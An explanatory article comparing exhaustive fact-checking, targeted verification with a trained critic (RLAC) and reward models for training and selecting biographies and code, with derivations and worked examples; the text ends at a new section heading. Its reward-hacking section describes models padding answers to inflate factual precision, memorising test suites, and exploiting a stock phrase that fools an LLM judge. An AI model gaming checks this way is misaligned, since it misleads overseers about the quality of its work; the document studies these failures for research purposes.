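# Targeted verification, exhaustive checking and reward models for factual text and code

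## Three ways to check a model's output

Output verification means deciding whether something a language model has written is correct. A biography is correct if its claims are true, and a program is correct if it does what the task asks on every input. Models write far more than people can read carefully, so developers leave much of this work to automatic checkers. Developers use the verdicts to train models and to pick the best of several finished answers.

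Three kinds of checker are in common use. Exhaustive checking checks every claim in a text or runs every available test on a program. Targeted verification, which some papers call selective verification, checks only the claims or tests most likely to expose a mistake. A reward model is a second neural network that takes an output and returns a score, without looking anything up or running any code. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the three most directly, using biographies and code.

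### A biography and a drawing function

This section uses two outputs from that paper's appendix as examples. One is an eight-sentence biography of Amina Wadud, a scholar of Islam, written by a generator (the model under test). Its first sentence describes her as a prominent Islamic scholar and theologian based in the United States, and its sixth as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The sixth sentence contains at least three atomic claims, which are short statements of a single fact: she led a Friday prayer, the prayer took place in a major American mosque, and no woman had done this before her. Wu and colleagues count an average of about 30 atomic claims in eight-sentence biographies and about 17 in four-sentence ones.

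The other example is `manage_canvas`, a short Python function for a drawing program. It takes a grid of pixels, each 0 (empty) or 1 (filled), and resizes, fills or clears it. The task asks that a resize fill the new area with empty pixels. The generated code looks tidy, but on a resize it returns a new grid of zeros, erasing the user's drawing. Nobody could check the function by trying every input, because even an eight-by-eight canvas has 2<sup>64</sup> possible states, about 18 billion billion, and the task puts no limit on the canvas size.

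### Checking every claim

The usual procedure for text goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Its automatic version has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, a search program retrieves passages from a chosen source, such as English Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and the claim, and judges the claim true or false.
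4. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

For a text $y$ with a list of atomic claims $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,].$$

If Wikipedia supports 27 of the 30 claims in the Wadud biography, the biography scores 0.90. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, divides the work into two stages, generating atomic facts and validating them.

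The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, which is why Min and colleagues chose them. The assumption that all claims matter equally is the weakest. Wu and colleagues, who argue for a rival method, cite a sentence about the singer and actor Aaron Kwok that a model could plausibly split into seven claims, six of them variations on the same statement, so that a single fact counts six times.

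FActScore also measures precision but not recall, so it does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Someone checking it sentence by sentence would find almost no errors, but the biography never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

The other drawback is cost. Min and colleagues paid human annotators about $4 to check one biography, and the texts they studied averaged between 26 and 41 claims. Their automatic checker's overall score for a model came within two percentage points of the human score, though its verdicts on single claims are less reliable. Speed has been a problem too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that VeriScore, a later checker of the same type, took two minutes per answer until they ran its requests in parallel, which cut the time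 to under five seconds.

### Running every test

For code, the unit of checking is the unit test, which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made this the standard measure with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. The headline figure, pass@1, is the share of problems that a single generated program solves. To reduce noise, the researchers generate $n$ programs per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ would pass:

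$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

With $k = 1$ the bracket reduces to $c/n$. Codex, the model in that paper, had a pass@1 of 28.8%.

"Exhaustive" means less for code than for text, because a test suite covers only a sample of the possible inputs. If the suite for `manage_canvas` fills a canvas, clears one, and resizes an empty one, the faulty code passes all three tests. Gaps like this are common enough to change published results. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, which lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3%.

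### Checking where a mistake is likely

Some claims in a text are more likely to be wrong than others. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, and that ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A checker that can guess where the errors are could therefore skip many claims without missing many errors.

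In Wu and colleagues' version of targeted verification, a language model called the critic reads the output and picks one claim that is probably false, or one test that the code will probably fail. A validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia or runs the code on the test. Wu and colleagues call any single requirement, such as one claim being true or one test passing, a rubric.

Before training, the critic flagged the opening sentence of the Wadud biography, with the objection that she was not a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. Looking up that claim would be a waste. After training, it flagged the sentence about the Friday prayer, with the objection that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York, not in a mosque. If the critic has chosen well, one lookup on that claim replaces 30.

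In the code example, the trained critic again proposed the more useful test. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas to two by two, which correct and faulty code handle identically. The trained critic proposed filling every pixel of a two-by-two canvas and then resizing it to three by three. A function that preserves the drawing returns four filled pixels and five empty ones, but the generated code returns nine empty ones. The validator gets the expected output by running a reference solution on the same input, so an error in that solution can make the verdict wrong.

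A failed check proves that something is wrong if the validator is right, but a passed check is much weaker evidence that the output is correct, because 29 claims remain unchecked and the critic may have failed to identify a false one. Papers usually count only verification calls (queries to the validator). This leaves out the compute used to run the critic, which has to read the whole output before it can choose a claim to check.

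Other researchers apply the idea to larger units than a claim or a test. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) selects which steps of a coding agent (a model that works through a programming task in many actions) to check. With checks on 4% of the steps, all in the final phase of the work, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks; with checks on every fifth step (21% of the steps), it solved 75.0%. The gap is small, but the choice of steps evidently mattered more than their number. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) selects whole answers for a second look. On a set of school mathematics problems, reviewing 3% of the answers gave an accuracy 1.06 points higher than reviewing all of them, partly because it avoided harmful changes to answers. But letting the model write a longer first attempt worked just as well and used fewer tokens.

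### Scoring without checking

A reward model learns from comparisons. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt $x$ and a person marks the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns hidden quality scores $r$ into the probability of such a choice:

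$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point gap between two answers' reward scores means people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs.

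Once trained, a reward model can score the Wadud biography in one reading without looking anything up, but the score isn't checked against Wikipedia. If the people who compared biographies liked confident detail, a confident but false sentence about a mosque may raise the score. The model also reads the canvas function without running it, so it will catch the lost drawing only if it has learned in training to recognise that kind of fault. Wu and colleagues add that the score is least reliable on outputs unlike those in the comparison data, and a generator in training tends to drift towards such outputs.

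### Training on a verdict, or choosing by it

All three methods can supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning the generator writes answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the two move apart. The reward $r$ can be a learned score, a FActScore, or a 1 or 0 from a single check.

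Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the problem above, in which the best policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. Let $h(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, with both probabilities taken given the prompt. It measures how much more likely the generator is to write $y$ than the frozen copy is. What remains is a loss on the generator itself:

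$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, and updates are largest when the generator currently ranks the worse answer higher.

This loss does not require a person to pick the winner. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, ran VeriScore on each, and paired answers that differed clearly in factual precision. Wu and colleagues paired outputs that passed the check the critic chose with outputs that failed it. Researchers can therefore compare checkers more cleanly by keeping the training algorithm fixed and changing only the checker.

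A check can also be useful with no training at all. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one that scores highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i).$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the reward model in this role as a reranker. With ten candidate biographies, exhaustive checking needs about 300 lookups, a critic that names one claim per biography needs ten, and a reward model needs none. But the critic gives only a pass-or-fail verdict, so it cannot rank the candidates that pass.

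The gain from generating many answers and selecting one depends heavily on the checker. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues then generated 100 programs per problem. The model solved 44.5% when they kept the program to which it assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they kept one that passed the tests. The last figure is a ceiling because they used the same tests to select and grade the programs.

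### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was supposed to measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines it for learned reward models, where it is best known, but checks against outside evidence can also be hacked.

In text, a claim checker can give a high score to an unhelpful answer. In early experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it was nearly useless. A model can also raise its precision by giving shorter answers, because an answer with a single correct claim has perfect precision.

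For code, the simplest hack is to memorise the tests. A version of `manage_canvas` could recognise the inputs in a known suite and return stored answers, with no drawing logic. It would pass every test in the suite but be useless for drawing. Reward models for code can also be hacked. Wu and colleagues report that one generator's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 91.5% to 89.0% after training against such a model, which they take as a sign of reward hacking.

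Best-of-N selection can go wrong in a similar way even though the generator never changes. A larger $N$ gives more chances of a good answer, but also more chances of a bad answer that the scorer rates highly. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics first rose and then fell as $N$ grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same rise and fall for a broad class of selection methods. Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable result. They prove that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal under mild conditions when performance is measured by how often the chosen answer beats a rival in a head-to-head comparison. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since this win rate is different from a factual error rate.

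### Declining to answer

Targeted verification is easy to confuse with selective generation, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, a paper in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, develop the idea for code. Their system wraps an existing generator in a selection function that either releases the program or returns "I don't know". It aims to control the false discovery rate, the share of wrong programs among those it releases:

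$$\Pr\big\{\text{program is wrong} \mid \text{system answers}\big\} \le \varepsilon,$$

and the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that the user sets. To decide which programs count as wrong, Jeong and colleagues generate tests by fuzzing, an automatic technique that produces many inputs to explore a program's paths, and they accept a program if it passes at least a set proportion of such tests in expectation.

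The selection function determines whether the user sees an answer, while a critic determines where the checking effort goes. A selective generator might withhold the canvas function, but nobody would learn from this that resizing erases the drawing. Selection also affects FActScore, which averages only over the prompts a model answers, so a model can improve its score by declining the hard ones. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies in the original study.

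### Why text and code differ

The claims in a finished biography can be listed, give or take some duplicates, but checking each one takes a search and a judgment by a language model. A single test run, by contrast, takes very little compute. *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models on synthetic programming problems, used about 24 million runs to verify 200,000 training samples. But no number of runs covers every canvas that a user might draw.

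A good critic therefore helps in different ways for text and code. Exhaustive checking already reaches every claim in a text, so a critic can mainly save lookups, and the number of verification calls is a fair measure of its benefit. For code, a critic is mainly useful for finding a test that the suite does not contain, like the filled canvas above, and the number of tests is a poor measure of that. Wu and colleagues therefore judge the code methods by pass@1 and report test counts only for completeness.

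## Theory: when a few chosen checks can replace a full check

If a biography contains 29 true claims and one false one, checking the false one is enough to show that the biography is not fully correct. Wu and colleagues base their training method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (RLAC), on this observation. The method works as intended only if the critic can find a false claim when there is one, the validator judges that claim correctly, and the critic and generator can train against each other without cycling through the same strategies. It also assumes that developers want flawless outputs rather than mostly correct ones.

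### From a full check to a search

Let $R(x,y,c)$ equal 1 if output $y$ for prompt $x$ satisfies rubric $c$, and 0 if it does not. An output is fully correct if it satisfies every rubric in the set $\mathcal{C}$ that applies to it, so the goal is a generator $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\prod_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R(x,y,c)\Big].$$

The product is 1 if every factor is 1, and 0 if even one factor is 0. The minimum of a list of ones and zeros behaves in exactly the same way:

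$$\prod_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R(x,y,c) = \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R(x,y,c).$$

This doesn't reduce the work yet, because finding the minimum by brute force still requires 30 lookups for the Wadud biography and trying every input for the canvas function.

The saving comes from handing the search to the critic, written $\pi_c$. The expected result of its check is a weighted average of ones and zeros. Such an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in the list, and it equals the smallest number if the critic puts all its weight on a failing rubric. Since the critic reads each output before choosing, it can pick a different rubric for each one, and a perfect critic reaches the minimum every time. The problem

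$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,c\sim\pi_c(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

therefore has the same solution as the original one. Wu and colleagues state this without a proof and cite earlier work on adversarial attacks, but the argument above is enough if the critic can be any function at all.

A real critic is a language model that misses some errors. Suppose it exposes a flawed output with probability $h$, and the validator makes no mistakes. Flawless outputs always pass, but some flawed ones pass too:

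$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \Pr(\text{flawless}) + (1-h)\,\Pr(\text{flawed}).$$

The reward then overstates how often the generator is fully correct, and the size of the overstatement depends on $h$.

### How often a few checks find an error

Checking claims at random gives a baseline. If $m$ of a text's $n$ claims are false, $k$ random checks find at least one false claim with probability

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

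If five of 30 claims are false, checking four at random finds at least one of the false claims 54% of the time, but this drops to 13% if only one claim is false.

Wu and colleagues' critic also makes four proposals per biography. If each proposal independently exposes an error with probability $q$, the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-q)^4$. Late in their training runs, about 40% of proposals exposed an error, for both text and code. At $q = 0.4$, four independent proposals would expose at least one error 87% of the time.

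| Checks on a 30-claim text | False claims | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 at random | 5 | 54% |
| 10 at random | 5 | 89% |
| 4 at random | 1 | 13% |
| 27 at random | 1 | 90% |
| 4 from a critic with $q = 0.4$ | at least 1 | 87% |

The critic's advantage over random checking is largest when errors are rare. If five claims are false, ten random checks do slightly better than the critic's four, but if only one is false, random checking has to cover almost the whole text to do as well. This assumes that the critic's hit rate stays at 0.4 as errors become rarer, which is hard to achieve with fewer errors to find.

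The 87% figure is also probably too high. A critic that proposes the same claim four times still has only a 40% chance of success. Hit rates also vary between texts. If each proposal succeeds 80% of the time on half the biographies and never on the other half, the average is still 40%, but four proposals expose an error in only half of the biographies. A critic could do better than 87% only by spreading its proposals over different suspicious claims.

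Code has no finite list of cases to sample from. If a bug appears on one input in a million, random testing needs about 700,000 tests for an even chance of finding it. A critic that reads the code and notices an unhandled case can propose the right input directly, so targeted checking could save far more checks for code than for text.

### The worst claim and the average claim

Checking a claim chosen at random measures something different from checking one chosen by a critic. If a checker picks one of a text's claims uniformly at random, the result is an unbiased estimate of the text's FActScore. For a text with 30 claims, this takes one lookup instead of 30.

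It is a very noisy estimate, though. For a text with 25 true claims out of 30, the score is 0.83, but a single check returns either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Averaging four checks reduces this to 0.18, and it takes about 20 to reach 0.05. The noise matters when building pairs for DPO. If one biography is 90% true and another is 80% true, checking one random claim in each gives the same verdict 74% of the time, which leaves no pair to train on. When the verdicts differ, the worse biography gets the better verdict 31% of the time.

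Even so, averaging over many outputs removes much of this noise, so random checking is a strong alternative to a critic if the goal is a high FActScore. Wu and colleagues tested a frozen critic and a validator with random verdicts, but not a critic that picks claims at random. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of RLAC's benefit comes from choosing claims well and how much from checking fewer of them.

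The result of a good critic's check reveals little about the share of a text's claims that are true. A perfect critic fails both a biography with one false claim and a biography with five, although most readers would prefer the first. When texts are long, few may be flawless even if the average share of true claims is high. If each of 30 claims is independently true with probability 0.97, the expected FActScore is 0.97, but only 40% of the texts are flawless. If the probability is 0.90, only 4% are.

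Taken literally, the worst-case goal would also make training difficult. If every candidate biography contains an error, a perfect critic fails them all and DPO has no pairs. Wu and colleagues mention a milder version of this problem, in which more proposals per output leave fewer candidates that pass every check, and so fewer pairs. An imperfect critic can help because a text with one error passes more often than a text with five (87% versus 46% with four random checks, for example). In practice, RLAC therefore rewards something between a flawless text and a good average. Wu and colleagues report FActScore rather than the share of flawless texts, and even their best eight-sentence biographies had about three false claims on average.

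The worst-case goal suits code better. A drawing function that erases the picture on every resize is broken, however well it fills and clears. For biographies, the same goal encourages a generator to say less, because deleting a claim never lowers the worst-case score. FActScore partly counters this, since deleting a true claim from a text with errors lowers the average. Wu and colleagues fix the number of sentences to limit the problem, but a generator can still put fewer facts into each sentence, as theirs did when trained against a frozen critic.

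### Is finding an error easier than avoiding one?

Wu and colleagues start the critic and the generator from the same language model, so the critic begins with no knowledge that the generator lacks. RLAC therefore depends on errors being easier to find than to avoid. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in mathematics in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Eight language models wrote questions, answered one another's questions and looked for errors in the answers. The study used a stronger model, GPT-5.4-high, as a substitute for ground truth.

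By that standard, the models' rates of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, but as critics they all agreed with GPT-5.4-high between 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 had the lowest rate of correct answers, 15.7%, but its agreement as a critic was 95.3%. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. Marro and colleagues also report each critic's F1 score, which does not count true negatives (correct verdicts in one of the two classes). A critic with agreement rate $A$ and no true negatives has an F1 score of $2A/(1+A)$. All eight reported scores match this formula to within about 0.001, so nearly all the agreement must be in a single class. Such agreement, even when high, is not enough to establish that a critic both catches wrong answers and accepts right ones, or to determine how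 many errors it missed.

In the same experiment, critics were usually right when they alleged an error. Automated judges upheld 566 allegations, rejected 10 and passed 44 to human experts. But the critics missed some errors. GPT-5.4-high compared 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, using only answers that no critic had proved wrong. It judged 160 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. These rates understate how often the critics missed errors, because two wrong answers can agree.

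It is unclear how far this carries over to biographies. A critic can recheck a step in a proof by working through it again, but it cannot work out by reasoning where Amina Wadud led a prayer. If the generator never learned the fact, a critic built from the same model probably did not either. However, the critic only needs to recognise which claim looks doubtful, since the validator can look up the right answer.

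### Training two models against each other

The derivation describes the best generator against the best critic. Wu and colleagues update the two models in turn and describe the generator they expect "upon convergence", but they do not prove that the process converges, so training may not reach either optimum.

Two models trained in this way can cycle indefinitely. Suppose a small generator can learn to get dates right or places right, but not both. While the critic flags dates, the generator improves its dates and its places get worse. The critic then gets more reward for flagging places, so the generator improves its places and its dates get worse.

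Training can also stop too early. If none of the critic's proposals identifies a real error, every output passes, so the generator has no failed outputs to learn from and the critic has no successful proposals. Both models then stop improving even if the texts are still full of errors, and the reward is the same as for a flawless generator.

RLAC's trained critic can evidently keep up with a changing generator for a while. In the code experiment, its hit rate stayed above 39% over three rounds, while a frozen critic's fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. The runs lasted five rounds on code and about 16 on text, which is too short to settle whether the process converges.

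### When the validator makes random mistakes

So far the validator has always been right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, work out what happens when it makes mistakes at random. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that the validator accepts a wrong output, and let $b$ be the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. A right output earns a reward of 1 with probability $1-b$, and a wrong output earns it with probability $a$. If $R^*$ is the true reward (1 or 0) and $\tilde{R}$ is the reward that the validator gives, both cases fit one line:

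$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}\mid R^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,R^*.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, wrong outputs receive an average reward of 0.1 and right ones 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the constant $a$ has no effect on the expected update, and the factor $1-a-b$ shortens the update without changing its direction. However, detecting a gap of 0.7 takes about twice as many samples as detecting a gap of 1.

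If $a + b = 1$, the gap disappears. This happens, for example, when verdicts are coin flips. When Wu and colleagues made the validator's verdicts random, the generator ended slightly worse than it started. If $a + b > 1$, training would favour wrong outputs.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by inverting the formula and using $(\tilde{R}-a)/(1-a-b)$ as the reward. In the example, an accepted output then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones. But when $a+b$ is close to 1, the division magnifies the noise. Cai and colleagues also give a method that needs only $b$. It weights accepted outputs by $b$ and rejected ones by $b-1$, so that the average update points in the right direction. Both methods improved training on mathematics problems, and the second was more stable under heavy noise.

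Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, which cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their correction after this step.

The same formula covers the critic's misses. A critic that exposes flawed outputs with probability $h$, paired with a perfect validator, gives the same expected reward as a full check with $a = 1-h$ and $b = 0$. One proposal with a hit rate of 0.4 shrinks the gap in expected reward between flawless and flawed outputs to 0.4, and four independent proposals raise it to 0.87. The best theoretical case for targeted verification is that, if the misses are random, a few good checks give a weaker version of the full signal, and more training data can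 make up the difference.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit

Cai and colleagues' formula holds only if the validator's mistakes do not depend on what the output says, but the researchers acknowledge that real mistakes often do. For instance, a stock opening phrase can make a language-model judge accept a wrong answer to a math problem.

To see why this is worse, let $a(y)$ be the false-positive rate for output $y$. Suppose 1% of wrong outputs contain a phrase that always fools the validator, and it catches all the others. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a wrong output with the phrase earns a reward of 1, whereas a right output earns $1-b$, or 0.8 if $b = 0.2$. Training therefore makes the phrase more common and raises the average false-positive rate, so an error rate measured beforehand gives little warning of the problem. Random mistakes, by contrast, keep the same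 rate throughout training and average out over many samples.

Targeted verification adds a risk of its own because the critic is rewarded whenever the validator rejects a claim, even a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and always gives the same verdict on the same claim. Exhaustive checking would then lower the score of a fully true text by about two points on average. But a text with 30 true claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one that the validator would reject, and under targeted verification, a critic that has learned to find such claims can make the whole text fail. The validator therefore has to be more accurate as the critic gets better at searching.

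A cruder way for a critic to earn easy rewards would be to attribute a false claim to a biography that doesn't contain it. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues use a validator that first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites.

### Picking the best of many with an imperfect score

With a reward model, everything depends on how closely the score follows the truth. Best-of-N selection gives the cleanest theoretical result. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, treat each candidate's true quality $G$ and its score $P$ as a pair of numbers from a joint normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The true quality then splits into a part that the score captures and a part that it does not:

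$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is independent of the scores. Choosing the highest score makes $P$ large but leaves $Z$ at its average of zero, so the expected quality of the chosen output is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big] \approx \rho\sqrt{2\ln N} \quad\text{for large } N.$$

The gain is proportional to the correlation. With a perfect score, the best of ten candidates is 1.54 standard deviations above average, and with $\rho = 0.5$ the chosen one is 0.77 above. Matching the perfect score's result with $\rho = 0.5$ takes a little under 600 candidates instead of ten. The large-$N$ approximation gives $N^{1/\rho^2}$, or 10,000, but Reddy M and Karmakar warn that it greatly overstates the number needed when $N$ is this small.

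In this model a poor score slows progress but never reverses it, though reversals do happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As Reddy M and Karmakar recount it, optimising against a fixed reward model kept raising the learned score, while true quality peaked and then fell. The normal model cannot produce this pattern because it treats the score's errors as noise, equally likely to help or hurt at every score level. It leaves out cases where the highest scores come disproportionately from outputs that fool the scorer.

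Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the fall with programs of four instructions each. Their learned scorer only counted which instructions appeared, without running the programs. They measured true quality as the share of eight test cases passed, which averaged 0.079 for a random program. Selecting by running the tests raised it to 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. When they selected by the learned score instead, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then dropped to 0.104. In a larger set of about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling. This is a small preprint study with a deliberately crude scorer, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how common it is with real reward models.

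Correlation can also be a poor guide to how well a scorer selects. In the larger set, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered only 0.32 of what perfect selection would have. Real language-model judges had a correlation with the truth of about 0.12, but with 32 candidates they delivered 0.74 of what perfect selection would have. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks the best candidates highest can do well even if its scores for the others are inaccurate. A version of the theory based on rankings predicted the judges' results with a median error of 4.1%.

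The danger is greater in training, because the generator changes too. Reddy M and Karmakar report that during GRPO training against a frozen reward model, the learned score rose while the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90%. Refitting the same reward model on a 10% stream of real results kept the measured reward six times higher than with the frozen one. A modest number of outside checks can therefore help even when a learned score supplies most of the signal, provided they cover the generator's current output.

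A pass-or-fail check behaves differently from a score when there are many candidates. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, considers a system that generates candidates one at a time and returns the first that passes. If a share $p$ of candidates is correct, the chance that a returned answer is correct is

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a},$$

however many attempts the system makes. In Emadi's example, with $p = 0.2$, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.1$, this comes to 82%. More attempts make it likelier that the user gets some answer, but they do not make the answer more trustworthy. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, each further attempt loses value on average, even when computation is free.

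The formula also lets us compare a few checks with a full one. Suppose one biography in five is flawless and the validator is perfect. A biography that passes an exhaustive check is certain to be flawless. If it passes a check of one proposal from a critic with a hit rate of 0.4, the probability that it is flawless rises from 20% to 29%, and after four independent proposals it reaches 66%. Passing four random checks raises it only to 22% if each flawed biography has a single false claim.

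## Training on factual text: one suspected claim, every claim, or a learned score

In theory, a few well-chosen checks can give nearly the same training signal as a full check. Wu and colleagues tested this on short biographies by training the same generators with RLAC's critic, with a check of every claim, and with a general-purpose reward model. They took 170 people from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, 120 for training and 50 for testing. The generators were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, openly available language models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for four or eight sentences.

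### One round of RLAC

The critic and the generator start as copies of the same model. Each round then has five steps:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of each of the 120 people, or 1,200 in total.
2. The critic reads each biography and makes four proposals, each naming one claim that is probably false.
3. For each proposal, the validator confirms that the claim really is in the biography and then looks it up in Wikipedia.
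4. DPO makes the generator more likely to write the biographies that passed, and less likely to write the biographies of the same person that failed.
5. DPO makes the critic more likely to produce proposals that exposed an error, and less likely to produce proposals that did not.

RLAC refreshes DPO's frozen copies of both models at the end of each round, so the generator can become very different from the initial model.

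The critic is prompted to rely on its existing knowledge and to reply in three lines: a reason, a sentence number, and the false claim in at most eight words. The prompt includes a worked example in which a paragraph about Albert Einstein gives his birthplace as New York City. The validator first checks whether the cited sentence entails the claim. If it doesn't, the proposal counts as a failure for the critic.

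In the Wadud example, the untrained critic's reason for flagging the first sentence just inserted a "not" into the sentence's claim. The validator should find support for the original claim in Wikipedia, so the critic would earn no reward. The trained critic flagged the sixth sentence and gave a competing fact, the church hall in New York, as its reason. If the validator finds no support for a mosque, the biography fails and the critic earns its reward. If the critic had made both proposals in the same round, they would form a training pair, with the one about the mosque as the better answer.

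The validator judges only the claim, so a critic can earn the reward even if its reason is wrong. Neither reply mentions the claim in the fourth sentence that Wadud is a professor at the University of Durham. One of the other three proposals could address that claim, but the reward doesn't encourage the four proposals to differ.

The paper isn't entirely clear about how many proposals decide whether a biography passes. The published algorithm uses one proposal to judge the biography and four more to train the critic. But an appendix describes a passing biography as one that survives all its checks, and the reported number of verification calls fits four checks per biography, not the algorithm's five. The number affects how strict the reward is, since a flawed biography is much more likely to survive one proposal than four.

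### The rival that checks every claim

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the exhaustive method, FactTune-FS. A model writes ten biographies of each person, and the automatic version of FActScore rates each one against Wikipedia. The ten biographies form 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring biography in each pair is marked as preferred. Ties are discarded, and DPO then trains the model on the remaining pairs.

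In the original experiments, FactTune-FS raised the FActScore of biographies by Llama-2 7B from 0.701 to 0.895. On average, the number of false claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, and the number of true claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The chat version of the same model, which Meta had trained on human preferences, scored 0.748. FactTune-FS is therefore a strong baseline, and Wu and colleagues trained it with several rounds of DPO instead of the original one.

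Tian and colleagues also tried a variant without lookups. It turns each claim into a question, has a language model answer the question 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of answers that match the most common one, on the assumption that a model answers consistently about things it knows. This variant reached 0.846 and achieved about three-quarters of the gain from checking Wikipedia, but the number of true claims fell slightly instead of rising.

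A full check also produces more informative pairs than a pass-or-fail verdict. RLAC can pair two biographies only if one passes and the other fails, so ten biographies make at most 25 pairs, when exactly five pass. RLAC's reward requires less checking per biography but yields less information from each.

### The rival that gives a score

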